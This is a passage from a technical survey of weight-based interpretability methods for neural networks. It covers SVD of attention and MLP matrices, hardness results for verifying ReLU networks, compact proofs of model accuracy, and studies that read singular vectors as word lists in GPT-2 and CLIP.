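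$$\sum_i f_i f_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane give a valid SVD, and the pair a program returns depends on the details of its arithmetic. That pair might include one of the features by chance, but it cannot include two, because no two of them are perpendicular. Other factorisations of this matrix cannot identify the features either, because rotating all three by the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged. An analyst would have to find them using other weights or data.

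Exact ties like this are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause similar trouble. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\, 1)$ has its singular vectors along the axes. If noise of size $\varepsilon$ appears in both off-diagonal entries, the singular vectors turn by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the singular values before the noise. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the vectors turn by about 32°. If the larger singular value were 2 instead of 1.01, the same noise would turn them by only 0.6°. In a larger matrix, though, the plane that two such vectors span hardly moves if the other singular values are well separated from theirs. When singular values are close together, it is safer to interpret the space their vectors span than each vector separately.

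Even a stable SVD returns no more components than the rank of the matrix. For an attention head in the smallest GPT-2, the limit is 64, however many features the head handles. In the same model, the SVD of an MLP layer's $W_{\text{in}}$ has at most 768 components, although the matrix feeds 3,072 neurons that each read their own direction.

Nonlinearities are what make it practical to store so many features. Put the three features above into the columns of a matrix $W$, and consider the network $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, which squeezes three inputs through two dimensions and tries to recover them. The product is

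$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first feature is present, the product is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, giving $(1, 0, 0)$, a perfect reconstruction. If the first two are both present, the output is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which has the right features at half strength. The arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* recovers the features of a toy network of this form as separate components of its weights, but the method needs data to learn them.

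The $-\tfrac12$ entries are a side effect of packing three features into a plane, although someone reading the matrix as a table would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) studies entries of this kind, which Olah and colleagues named *interference weights* in 2025. Its method learns to rank a toy network's weights by importance, then sets all but the top ones to zero and measures the loss on test data. With enough of the interference removed, the loss fell below that of the original network. Some of the interference was therefore raising the loss, but the method needed data to rank the weights. A large entry in a token table could also be interference, and a reader could not tell from its size alone.

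### Softmax and layer normalisation

The strength of a component in an attention layer's QK matrix is a poor guide to its effect, because the same component can matter a great deal in one context and hardly at all in another. Suppose there are two source tokens and one scores 1 higher than the other. It gets 73% of the attention, and doubling the QK matrix raises this to 88%. If it scores 10 higher, it already gets 99.995%, and doubling the matrix changes almost nothing.

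A component that adds 100 to the score of every source has no effect, but the SVD would still rank it above a component that adds 1 to the scores of names only. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so a component that writes the same number to every entry of the residual stream also has no influence on any later layer, whatever its singular value. Analysts can remove both kinds of component in advance by subtracting the relevant averages from the weights, which requires no data.

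They cannot do the same for the division in layer normalisation. Suppose one head writes $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ to a residual stream with four entries. The standard deviation is 0.71, so the next layer receives $(1.41, -1.41, 0, 0)$. If a second head then adds $(0, 0, 7, -7)$, the standard deviation rises to 5 and the next layer receives $(0.2, -0.2, 1.4, -1.4)$. The first head's contribution has shrunk to a seventh of its former size, although the second head wrote in a perpendicular direction and comparing the two heads' weights would show no interaction between them.

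### Bounding a nonlinearity

These examples are objections to treating a network as linear, but they don't rule out static analysis, which can also bound a nonlinearity's output. For instance, if a neuron's input lies between $-1$ and 1, its ReLU output lies between 0 and 1.

For the network that computes $|x|$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but looser than the true maximum of 1, because it allows for both neurons being active at once, which never happens. Splitting the problem into $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$ gives a bound of exactly 1, because in each half one neuron is off and the other is linear.

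Once an analyst fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, a ReLU network is linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find its largest and smallest outputs efficiently. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact in its proofs. The difficulty is that a layer with 3,072 ReLUs has $2^{3072}$ on-off combinations, a number with 925 digits, though many of them can never occur.

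Probably no method can always avoid this explosion. *Verification* asks whether a claim about a network's output holds for every input in some region. A single bad input refutes the claim, but there may be no short way to confirm it. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, for any region that contains a small ball of points. Earlier proofs needed either many outputs or many layers. This hardness means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The hardness comes from the nonlinearity. When the only activation function is the identity, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces the corresponding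 problem to linear programming, which can be solved in polynomial time.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) turns a logic puzzle into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Each clause becomes four ReLU neurons, and the network's largest possible output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. A method that could always find the largest output quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

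Soltanalian tested whether this difficulty depends on finely tuned weights by adding a little random noise to every weight and bias, and proved that, under a standard assumption, there is still no exact verification method that is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether the output ever reaches zero is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. All of these results concern worst-case networks. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and a trained network may well have structure that a proof can exploit.

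### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use structure in the weights to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy with less work than running it on every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head, no MLP layer and no layer normalisation. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

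They first worked out what the models do. The QK table has one dominant singular component, with a singular value of around 7,800, while the next is around 13. This large gap means the singular vectors are well determined. The query-side vector is almost constant, so the last number barely affects which sources the head attends to. The source-side vector increases with the number, and each step up multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. The OV table then copies whatever the head attends to, so the head outputs the largest number.

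A proof consists of a program that takes the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program needs. They compared 102 strategies, five of which are shown in the table, and repeated the work on 604 further models with various sequence lengths.

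| What the program does | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bounds parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replaces the QK table with a low-rank approximation | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Does the same, but bounds the approximation error by SVD alone | 4 million | 28.4% |

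The second strategy handles softmax exactly. The margin between the right answer and a wrong one, multiplied by the softmax denominator, is a sum of terms, one for each position. Suppose a sequence has fixed largest and last numbers and two other numbers. If the margin is positive when both of the others are 5 and when both are 9, it must also be positive when one is 5 and the other is 9, because its sum is the average of the other two. The program therefore never has to check the mixed sequences. However, it counts a mixed sequence as wrong if any of the corresponding simpler ones fails, which is one reason the proved accuracy falls to 95.3%.

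Shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers, so they bound each part of the model separately and assume that the worst cases coincide, as in the loose bound for $|x|$. One trick is to first split each part into its average and its deviations from that average, which leaves fewer worst cases to combine. Without this trick, the 70.2% falls to 34.9%.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone who uses SVD. A low-rank approximation of the QK table is very accurate, but the program still has to bound the small remainder. Singular values limit how much the remainder can stretch a vector in any direction, while softmax depends only on differences between the scores in a row. Bounding those differences gives 67.5%, compared with 28.4% from the SVD alone. For the direct path, the figures are 63.3% and practically zero.

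Gross and colleagues also tried to approximate each matrix that makes up the QK table, rather than the finished table, by a matrix of rank one. Each approximation has a small error, but the program has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They call this "compounding structureless noise" and consider it a major obstacle. Errors in real networks usually seem to largely cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why.

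### Proofs that include an MLP layer

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to an MLP layer with ReLUs. The paper's transformers add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Their attention weights are fixed and equal, so the layer's 512 ReLUs are the only nonlinearity. Earlier work had found that such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, but had established what the MLP layer does with these waves only by trying every input.

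In the weights, Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mostly reads one frequency, shifted by some angle $\phi$, and writes to the output at the same frequency label with a shift of almost exactly $2\phi$. Across the neurons the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. A sum over evenly spread angles approximates an integral, and here the integral has a simple value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

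The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer $c$ equals $a+b$. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve.

A linear reading of this trained network misses the main computation. Since $\text{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z|$, the layer splits into a linear half, which a product of matrices describes perfectly, and an absolute-value half, which the product leaves out. In the integral above, the linear half is zero and the absolute-value half produces the whole answer. In the trained models, most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, through which the linear half strengthens the correct answer for pairs of numbers where the main computation is weak. Multiplying the two matrices together would therefore reveal this correction but not the main computation.

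The interpretation also gives a proven bound on the approximation error. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error for all inputs at once. Calculating the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For the four main frequencies of one model, the bounds were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual errors, measured by trying every input, were 3% to 5%. Even a bound ten or more times larger than the actual error rules out many wrong explanations, because a mistaken account of the layer would probably give a bound above 100%. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models and found matching input and output frequencies for every neuron in only 100 of them, so the account doesn't fit all networks that learn the task.

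Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Two earlier groups disagreed about the algorithm that networks learn when trained to combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third account and turned it into a proof. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers, and checks that the real network's scores are close enough to the idealised ones for the right answer to still score highest. For permutations of five objects, it ran three times faster than checking every input, but it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the trained networks. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. This is evidence for their account, although a proof based on one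 of the earlier explanations may still exist.

### Attempts on language models

These proofs all required people to reverse engineer a small model by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate this step for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It uses a *crosscoder*, a set of feature directions that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers at once, so the method depends on data from the start. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the reconstruction error after layer $l$, the proof uses

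$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that arises in the layer. If every layer could double an error, twelve layers would multiply the first one by 4,096. The resulting limits were informative for single MLP layers but useless for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. If the neuron were linear, an analyst could work out each feature's effect separately and add them up, but with ReLU, one feature's effect depends on whether the others have switched the neuron on. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the total input from features on average. A penalty during training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. This made the features easier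 to analyse separately, but the limits for the whole model remained useless.

Other researchers have settled for guarantees about small regions of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds parts of vision models that provably behave like the full model throughout a region. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention, such as which tokens get the most of it, that hold for all small changes to one input. Their method carries a set of possible vectors through the layers while exactly preserving the facts that attention shares add up to one and that a vector's entries average zero after layer normalisation subtracts their mean.

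In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied *transcoders*, more readable layers trained to imitate MLP layers, in GPT-2 and other language models. They used verification to bound how far a transcoder can depart from the original layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. The bounds grew in later layers. Searching for bad inputs also found larger differences there, so loose bounds alone don't explain the growth. Verifiers could not yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to restart at each layer from activations of the altered sentences. The guarantees therefore cover only single layers, and they depend on running the model to choose which vectors to check.

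### Estimates in place of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest avoiding compounding errors by giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens. Such an estimate can account for a nonlinearity without running any inputs, as the network that computes $|x|$ shows. Suppose $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each ReLU then has an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. The network's average output is therefore about 0.80, whereas multiplying the matrices together would give an estimate of zero.

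Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed this idea at the Alignment Research Center in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It can also track higher-order statistics, which describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it estimated the average output more accurately than running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the squared error. Its advantage was even larger for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs, which random inputs seldom produce.

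However, these networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a known distribution. Training gives weights structure that could make such estimates easier or harder, and nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of text a language model will receive.

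## What people find when they inspect singular vectors

Researchers can factor a language model's weight matrices and inspect the parts, although they can't yet prove much about the whole model. They tried this first on image classifiers. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) flattened each convolutional filter into a row of a matrix, took the SVD, and studied which images aligned with the strongest directions. Brown later reported that the top direction was consistently harder to interpret and often resembled a texture common to many classes, such as fur, while other directions were sometimes clearer than single neurons.

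Millidge and Black brought the method to language models in 2022 with their work on GPT-2.

### From a singular vector to a list of words

They start with an attention head's OV matrix, or with one of an MLP layer's two matrices, and compute its SVD. From each pair of singular vectors they keep the one on the residual-stream side. For $W_{\text{in}}$ this is the direction the matrix reads, $v_i$, and for $W_{\text{out}}$ it is the direction the matrix writes, $u_i$. An OV matrix has the residual stream on both sides. Millidge and Black show one vector from each pair, and their discussion treats it as something the head writes. They then multiply the vector by the unembedding,

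$$s_i = W_U\, u_i ,$$

which gives one score per token, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

For a written direction, $s_i$ is the change in the model's output scores if the direction reached the end of the model unchanged, ignoring layer normalisation. For a read direction, the natural score is $W_E^\top v_i$, which measures how strongly each token's embedding would trigger the component. In GPT-2, the two formulas use the same matrix. Both scores ignore the effects of the layers in between.

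A list from one side of a matrix can also be misleading. Take the three-token head from the pathway example, with embeddings $A = (1,0)$, $B = (0,1)$ and $C = (1,1)$ and the OV matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,-1)$. Its SVD is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
= 2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
+ 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

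The second component writes along $(0,1)$, which gives A, B and C the scores 0, 1 and 1. It reads along $(0,-1)$, so when the head attends to B, this component lowers B's score. Someone who saw only the list "B, C" would probably guess that the component promotes those tokens. Flipping the signs of both vectors gives an equally valid SVD in which B and C have the lowest scores, so a reader needs both vectors to tell that the component suppresses the tokens it reads.

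For an MLP matrix, the other vector of the pair lies in the hidden layer and can't be translated directly into tokens. To address this, Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, couple each direction that detects an input pattern with a direction the MLP layer writes in response. They report that in GPT-2 models their method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that require training a second model.

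### What the lists contained

Most of Millidge and Black's examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks with 16 heads each. In head 10 of block 22, one direction matched words about writing, and others matched words about recordings, newspapers and Twitter. They often saw heads like this, with a broad topic and directions that covered different aspects of it. Head 3 of the same block had no such topic, but had separate directions for frost, rain, dogs and the undead. Some of head 2's directions picked out punctuation patterns, and Millidge and Black could make no sense of others.

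The first direction was rarely informative. It usually had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. Millidge and Black guessed that the tokens listed for the first direction in head 3 were the least frequent ones. A commenter later noticed that the list included "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon", which were known by then to be extremely rare.

Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, Millidge and Black read both ends of each direction. The two ends often represented different aspects of one topic, and sometimes opposites, such as fire and ice in head 3. They think this makes sense for concepts that seldom occur together. A vector cannot point both ways along a direction at once, so a network loses little by putting two such concepts at opposite ends.

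Individual directions in the MLP layers also tended to have one theme, but a single layer covered many unrelated themes. The lists stayed readable further down the spectrum than in the heads, past the fiftieth direction, but most were unreadable by the hundredth. The difference from the heads is expected, because an OV matrix in this model has only 64 nonzero singular values.

The method failed on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that attention often depends on syntax, which lists of words would not reveal. Some QK matrices, such as those of induction heads, also read what another head has written, which need not resemble the embedding of any word. The problem may therefore be the translation into tokens rather than the SVD. Gross and colleagues found a clear QK component in their one-layer models, where the head reads embeddings directly. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head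 Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that Kamoda and colleagues (2025) used QK matrices from the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 to explain, without running the model, how it rejoins split words.

### Counting the readable directions

Millidge and Black inspected the first 40 directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ in every layer of GPT-2 medium by hand, 960 in all, to avoid relying on selected examples. This took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists that mixed themes and usually rejected doubtful cases. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with layer depth. Within the 40 directions, it was low for the first, highest in the middle, and lower again towards the fortieth.

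Labelling the first 50 directions of every head in the model by hand would have taken about another 100 hours, so they tried GPT-3. They first gave it the tokens as a question from a verbal aptitude test and asked what most of the words had in common. They then asked it whether the proposed answer was right, and counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps. They ran this on the first 30 directions of both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large, or 4,320 directions. The interpretable share typically rose from 40–50% in the early blocks to 80–90% in later ones, with a slight dip at the end. When directions were grouped by their position in the spectrum, the share stayed at about 70–80% through the thirtieth direction.

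Millidge and Black call the difference between the two curves a major inconsistency and leave it unresolved. Their prompts may partly explain it. One of the worked examples they gave GPT-3 labels a list of very common tokens, including "the", "a" and a comma, as "prepositions". The label is wrong, and the first direction usually produces this kind of list, which they had rejected by hand.

GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. The second prompt caught some of these, but Millidge and Black thought the results still overstated how much was interpretable. This bias would make a real decline look smaller. Suppose a labeller accepts every coherent list and half of the meaningless ones. If the coherent share fell from 60% to 40%, the share it accepted would fall only from 80% to 70%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Running the labeller on lists from random matrices would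 have measured how often it accepts meaningless lists, but Millidge and Black don't report doing this.

The hand labels are not a firm standard either. One example in the second prompt lists fifteen tokens, including "balloon", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA", and gives "no shared meaning" as the correct answer. By a generous count, ten of the fifteen (67%) relate to air or flight. This is just under the threshold, and a slightly more lenient reader would have accepted the list as meaningful. Millidge and Black admit that many of their own labels were debatable and that they sometimes preferred GPT-3's.

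A label is easier to check if it predicts which passages activate a feature. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two ends of each singular vector as separate features and searches five million tokens of text for the passages that activate each feature most strongly. An automated tool writes a label from 16 of these passages, and the label is scored on 28 examples, 8 that activate the feature and 20 that don't. This method also works for query and key directions because it doesn't translate them into tokens, but the labels depend on the text searched.

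### Why later layers look clearer

Millidge and Black interpreted the rise with depth as a sign that later layers work with meanings people recognise. In early layers they found more directions for adverb endings, numbers and word fragments, along with loose associations such as words typical of sports articles.

But translating directions into tokens also suits later layers better. A direction from the last block goes almost straight to the unembedding, whereas a direction from the second block of GPT-2 medium first passes 22 more blocks that can respond to it. An early direction could therefore have a clear function even if the tokens it translates into make no sense.

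Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how well the translation works at each depth of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They added a written direction to the residual stream while the model processed short texts, then compared the change in output scores with the scores from projecting the direction straight to the vocabulary. For MLP layers, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and reached 0.91 in the last. For attention layers, it ranged from about zero to 0.53 in the first six layers and was 0.75 in the last. The correlations rose unevenly in between.

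The list of top tokens for an early MLP direction therefore says almost nothing about its effect on the output. Early directions may or may not have clear meanings, but incoherent lists are poor evidence that they lack them. (Manvi and Tajreen also announce that every matrix passed their tests. A correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass this one, and they waived it for the first six layers, so the correlations are more useful than the verdict.)

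### Where the themes might come from

As a control, Millidge and Black applied their procedure to matrices of random Gaussian numbers. The resulting lists had no themes, so the procedure does not produce coherent lists from every matrix.

A commenter pointed to an older technique, latent semantic analysis. It starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document, gives less weight to very common words, and takes the SVD. The resulting dimensions are often interpretable too, even though they come only from word counts. The commenter was unsure whether this makes interpretable directions weak evidence that a network processes meaning, or whether much of what people call processing meaning is simple association. They suggested checking whether the loose associations in the early layers match what latent semantic analysis finds, while the later layers go beyond it.

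A transformer holds word statistics of this kind in its embedding and unembedding matrices, and Millidge and Black used those matrices to produce all their lists. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) took the SVD of the unembedding alone in three models and read the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one direction gave software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and others gave Chinese characters or numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the tightest clusters were English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s, and another direction gave adverbs such as "obviously" and "needlessly". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, several directions gave Korean characters. This calculation uses no attention heads or MLP layers, yet it produces lists much like those of Millidge and Black.

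Miyashita's evidence only weakly supports the conclusions about each company's training data and how carefully it was curated. The published code reads only one end of each direction, and the choice of end is arbitrary. The paper scores each cluster by the average cosine similarity of its tokens' unembedding rows, but the tokens were listed because those rows share a large component, so some similarity is guaranteed. Miyashita also reports offensive vocabulary in several of Qwen's directions but declines to print it, so readers cannot judge it.

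The paper also uses the same SVD to find *glitch tokens*, which are in the vocabulary but so rare in training that models behave erratically when given them. Miyashita adds up the absolute sizes of a token's components along all singular directions, weighted by the singular values, and flags tokens with unusually low totals. In GPT-OSS-120B this flags 9,819 tokens, about 5% of the vocabulary, including a Chinese token already well known as a glitch. The squares of these weighted components add up to the squared length of the token's row, so flagging tokens by row length, which needs no SVD, might work nearly as well. Miyashita has not yet tested the method against known lists of glitch tokens.

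Simple geometry shows how an embedding can produce themes. A token with embedding $e_t$ scores $e_t \cdot u$ on a direction $u$ of length one, and for any two tokens

$$\lvert e_s \cdot u - e_t \cdot u \rvert \le \lVert e_s - e_t \rVert .$$

If "dog" and "puppy" have nearby embeddings, every direction gives them similar scores. So a direction that points close to "dog" also ranks "puppy" and other related words highly, even if the layer has nothing to do with animals in general. A random direction in GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given token's embedding, so it points close to none of them, and its highest-scoring tokens are unrelated to each other.

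The Gaussian control therefore shows that training made the matrices point towards regions where related words lie. But the themes could still come from the embedding. A stricter control, which Millidge and Black do not report, would draw random directions with the same covariance as the embeddings, so that they favour the same regions. If those directions gave coherent lists as often as the trained matrices do, there would be little reason to credit the layers with the themes.

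### Whether the model uses the directions

A direction with a large singular value and a coherent list may still matter little if ordinary text rarely activates it. The Gaussian control cannot test for this because it uses no text.

Manvi and Tajreen prefer to cut a matrix into blocks of columns and take the SVD of each block. In the MLP layer at index 12, they found that the average direction from a block accounted for 12.2% of the squared length of the layer's output on Wikipedia text, beyond what a random direction would. The average for the strongest directions of the whole matrix was 1.5%. With their default settings, however, each average is over 36 directions, and 36 perpendicular directions cannot average more than 1/36, or 2.8%. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so together they account for about 54% of the output. The block directions add up to more than 400%, which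 is possible only because they overlap heavily. Manvi and Tajreen interpret the results differently, but on this reading ordinary SVD does rather well, since 36 of the matrix's 2,304 directions account for about half of the layer's output. Some of that half could be a constant that the layer adds to every token, though, and these numbers don't measure whether the directions have readable lists.

Millidge and Black tried a more direct test, in which they deleted single directions from the weights:

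$$\hat{M} = M - \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

This leaves all the other components unchanged. They took a direction from head 3 of block 22 whose list was about fire, and gave the model a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire". Deleting the direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions from the same head. Deleting a direction they associated with ice raised it.

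This is better evidence than a list, because the label correctly indicated which word the model would get worse at predicting. But it is only one word in one late-layer head, and translation into tokens works best in late layers. Millidge and Black also found that removing a direction from one head or MLP layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. They suspect that many layers do similar work, so the others compensate. When a commenter asked what would happen if they deleted all the interpretable directions, or all the uninterpretable ones, they said they had not tried it and expected either to do too much damage to be informative. Ahmad and colleagues have since tested singular directions on whole tasks.

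Another of their experiments shows that a singular vector's top tokens leave out most of its direction. They built a search tool that turns a set of query words into a vector and looks for singular vectors that point the same way. Even when the query consisted of a singular vector's own top tokens, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original, which means it accounted for about a quarter of the original's squared length.

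### Better descriptions for an image model

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) address this loss in CLIP, a type of model that turns images and captions into vectors in one shared space. They take the SVD of each head's OV matrix in the part of the model that processes images. They then pass the written directions through CLIP's final projection into the shared space, where they can compare a direction with the vector of any phrase. Their phrases come from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million concepts.

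Listing the closest phrases has the same weakness as listing top tokens. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the database has only "red" and "apple", the closest phrase gives half of the meaning. Gentile and colleagues therefore describe each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases, with no negative weights. Their algorithm picks the closest phrase first, subtracts what it explains, and looks for a phrase that fits the remainder $r$. To keep the description coherent, it chooses the phrase with vector $c$ that maximises

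$$c \cdot r + \frac{\lambda}{\lvert S \rvert} \sum_{s \in S} c \cdot s ,$$

where $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far. The second term rewards similarity to them, and $\lambda$, usually 0.3, sets how much this counts. After each choice the algorithm recalculates all the weights.

Using only the closest phrases produced coherent lists but reconstructed the direction poorly, even with 50 phrases. Without the second term, the algorithm reconstructed directions well, but from largely unrelated phrases. The full version fell between these two in both reconstruction quality and coherence, which GPT-5-mini judged. No version fully reconstructed every direction, but when Gentile and colleagues replaced all the last layer's written directions with reconstructions from 5 to 50 phrases, the model's image classification accuracy hardly changed.

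They studied the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model, which have 64 heads and 4,096 directions in total. One head in the last layer dealt with colours, another with materials, and a third with letters, apparently picked up from watermarks. They described one direction in an earlier layer with the phrases "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have only the number two in common. They also described the directions that heads read. The strongest component of the colour head reads yellowish colours and writes red, and another reads yellow and writes blue, so these components do more than pass a colour along.

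The descriptions improved towards the last layer, as they did in GPT-2. Gentile and colleagues offer the same two explanations, that later layers represent more abstract concepts and that the final projection suits them better. Within the last layer, the descriptions fitted read directions slightly worse than written ones, although both belong to the same heads. This favours the second explanation, because what a head reads comes from earlier layers and so should be a little further from the space that the final projection takes as input.

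The SVD needs no data, but the descriptions involve running the model at two steps, even though the paper calls the method data-free. CLIP's text encoder produces the phrase vectors. Gentile and colleagues first subtract an average from each side, image and text, because CLIP keeps the two in separate regions of the shared space. The image average comes from CC12M, a collection of some 12 million captioned pictures. A method that uses a single average depends much less on data than one that uses a full set of activations, but a different collection could shift every description a little.

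They then used the descriptions to decide which singular values to change. One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that shows land birds on water backgrounds and water birds on land backgrounds. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each description concerned backgrounds or locations, and they set the singular values of the highly rated directions to zero. To make the model avoid unsafe images and captions, they suppressed directions related to subjects such as violence and nudity. For three ordinary classification tasks, they strengthened directions whose descriptions resembled the concepts behind the class names and weakened the rest by up to 20%.

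| Test | Original model | Random edits | Edits chosen by description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, all pictures | 73.5% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9% | 45.1% | 70.6% |
| Safe result for an unsafe text query | 29.3% | – | 29.5% |
| Safe result for an unsafe image query | 38.9% | – | 40.4% |
| Flower species | 76.5% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Aircraft models | 36.6% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
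| Textures | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.9% |

The Waterbirds result is the strongest evidence here that descriptions of singular vectors identify something the model uses. Removing the same number of random directions made accuracy slightly worse. But an earlier method achieved most of the gain without working with single directions. It used activations to choose whole heads to remove, and reached 68.0% accuracy on the worst group.

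The other gains were small. For unsafe text queries, the edit achieved almost nothing, while a version of CLIP trained for the purpose reached 46.3%. Gentile and colleagues also used an odd procedure. They set the singular values of strongly related directions to zero but those of moderately related ones to −1, which makes these heads write the opposite of what they wrote before.

Such edits set the singular value to zero, which removes both ends of a direction, and the fire and ice example from GPT-2 suggests that both ends matter. A sum with no negative weights describes only one end, and the arbitrary sign of the SVD determines which. A direction that looks like pure background may therefore have something useful at its other end, and an unsafe concept may go unnoticed because the algorithm described the harmless end. Describing each direction a second time with its sign flipped would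 reveal such cases without further data.

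## Reading attention heads and neurons as maps between words

The OV table from the pathway expansion shows which inputs lead to which outputs, which a token list for one side of a singular vector doesn't. But a large model has far too many pathways to multiply them all out, so researchers usually keep only the shortest ones. They treat a single head or neuron as if it sat directly between the embedding and the unembedding, and read it as a map from words to words.

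This shortcut assumes that every layer represents words using roughly the same directions as the embedding and unembedding, which is more accurate for some layers than others.

### Projecting all the weights onto the vocabulary

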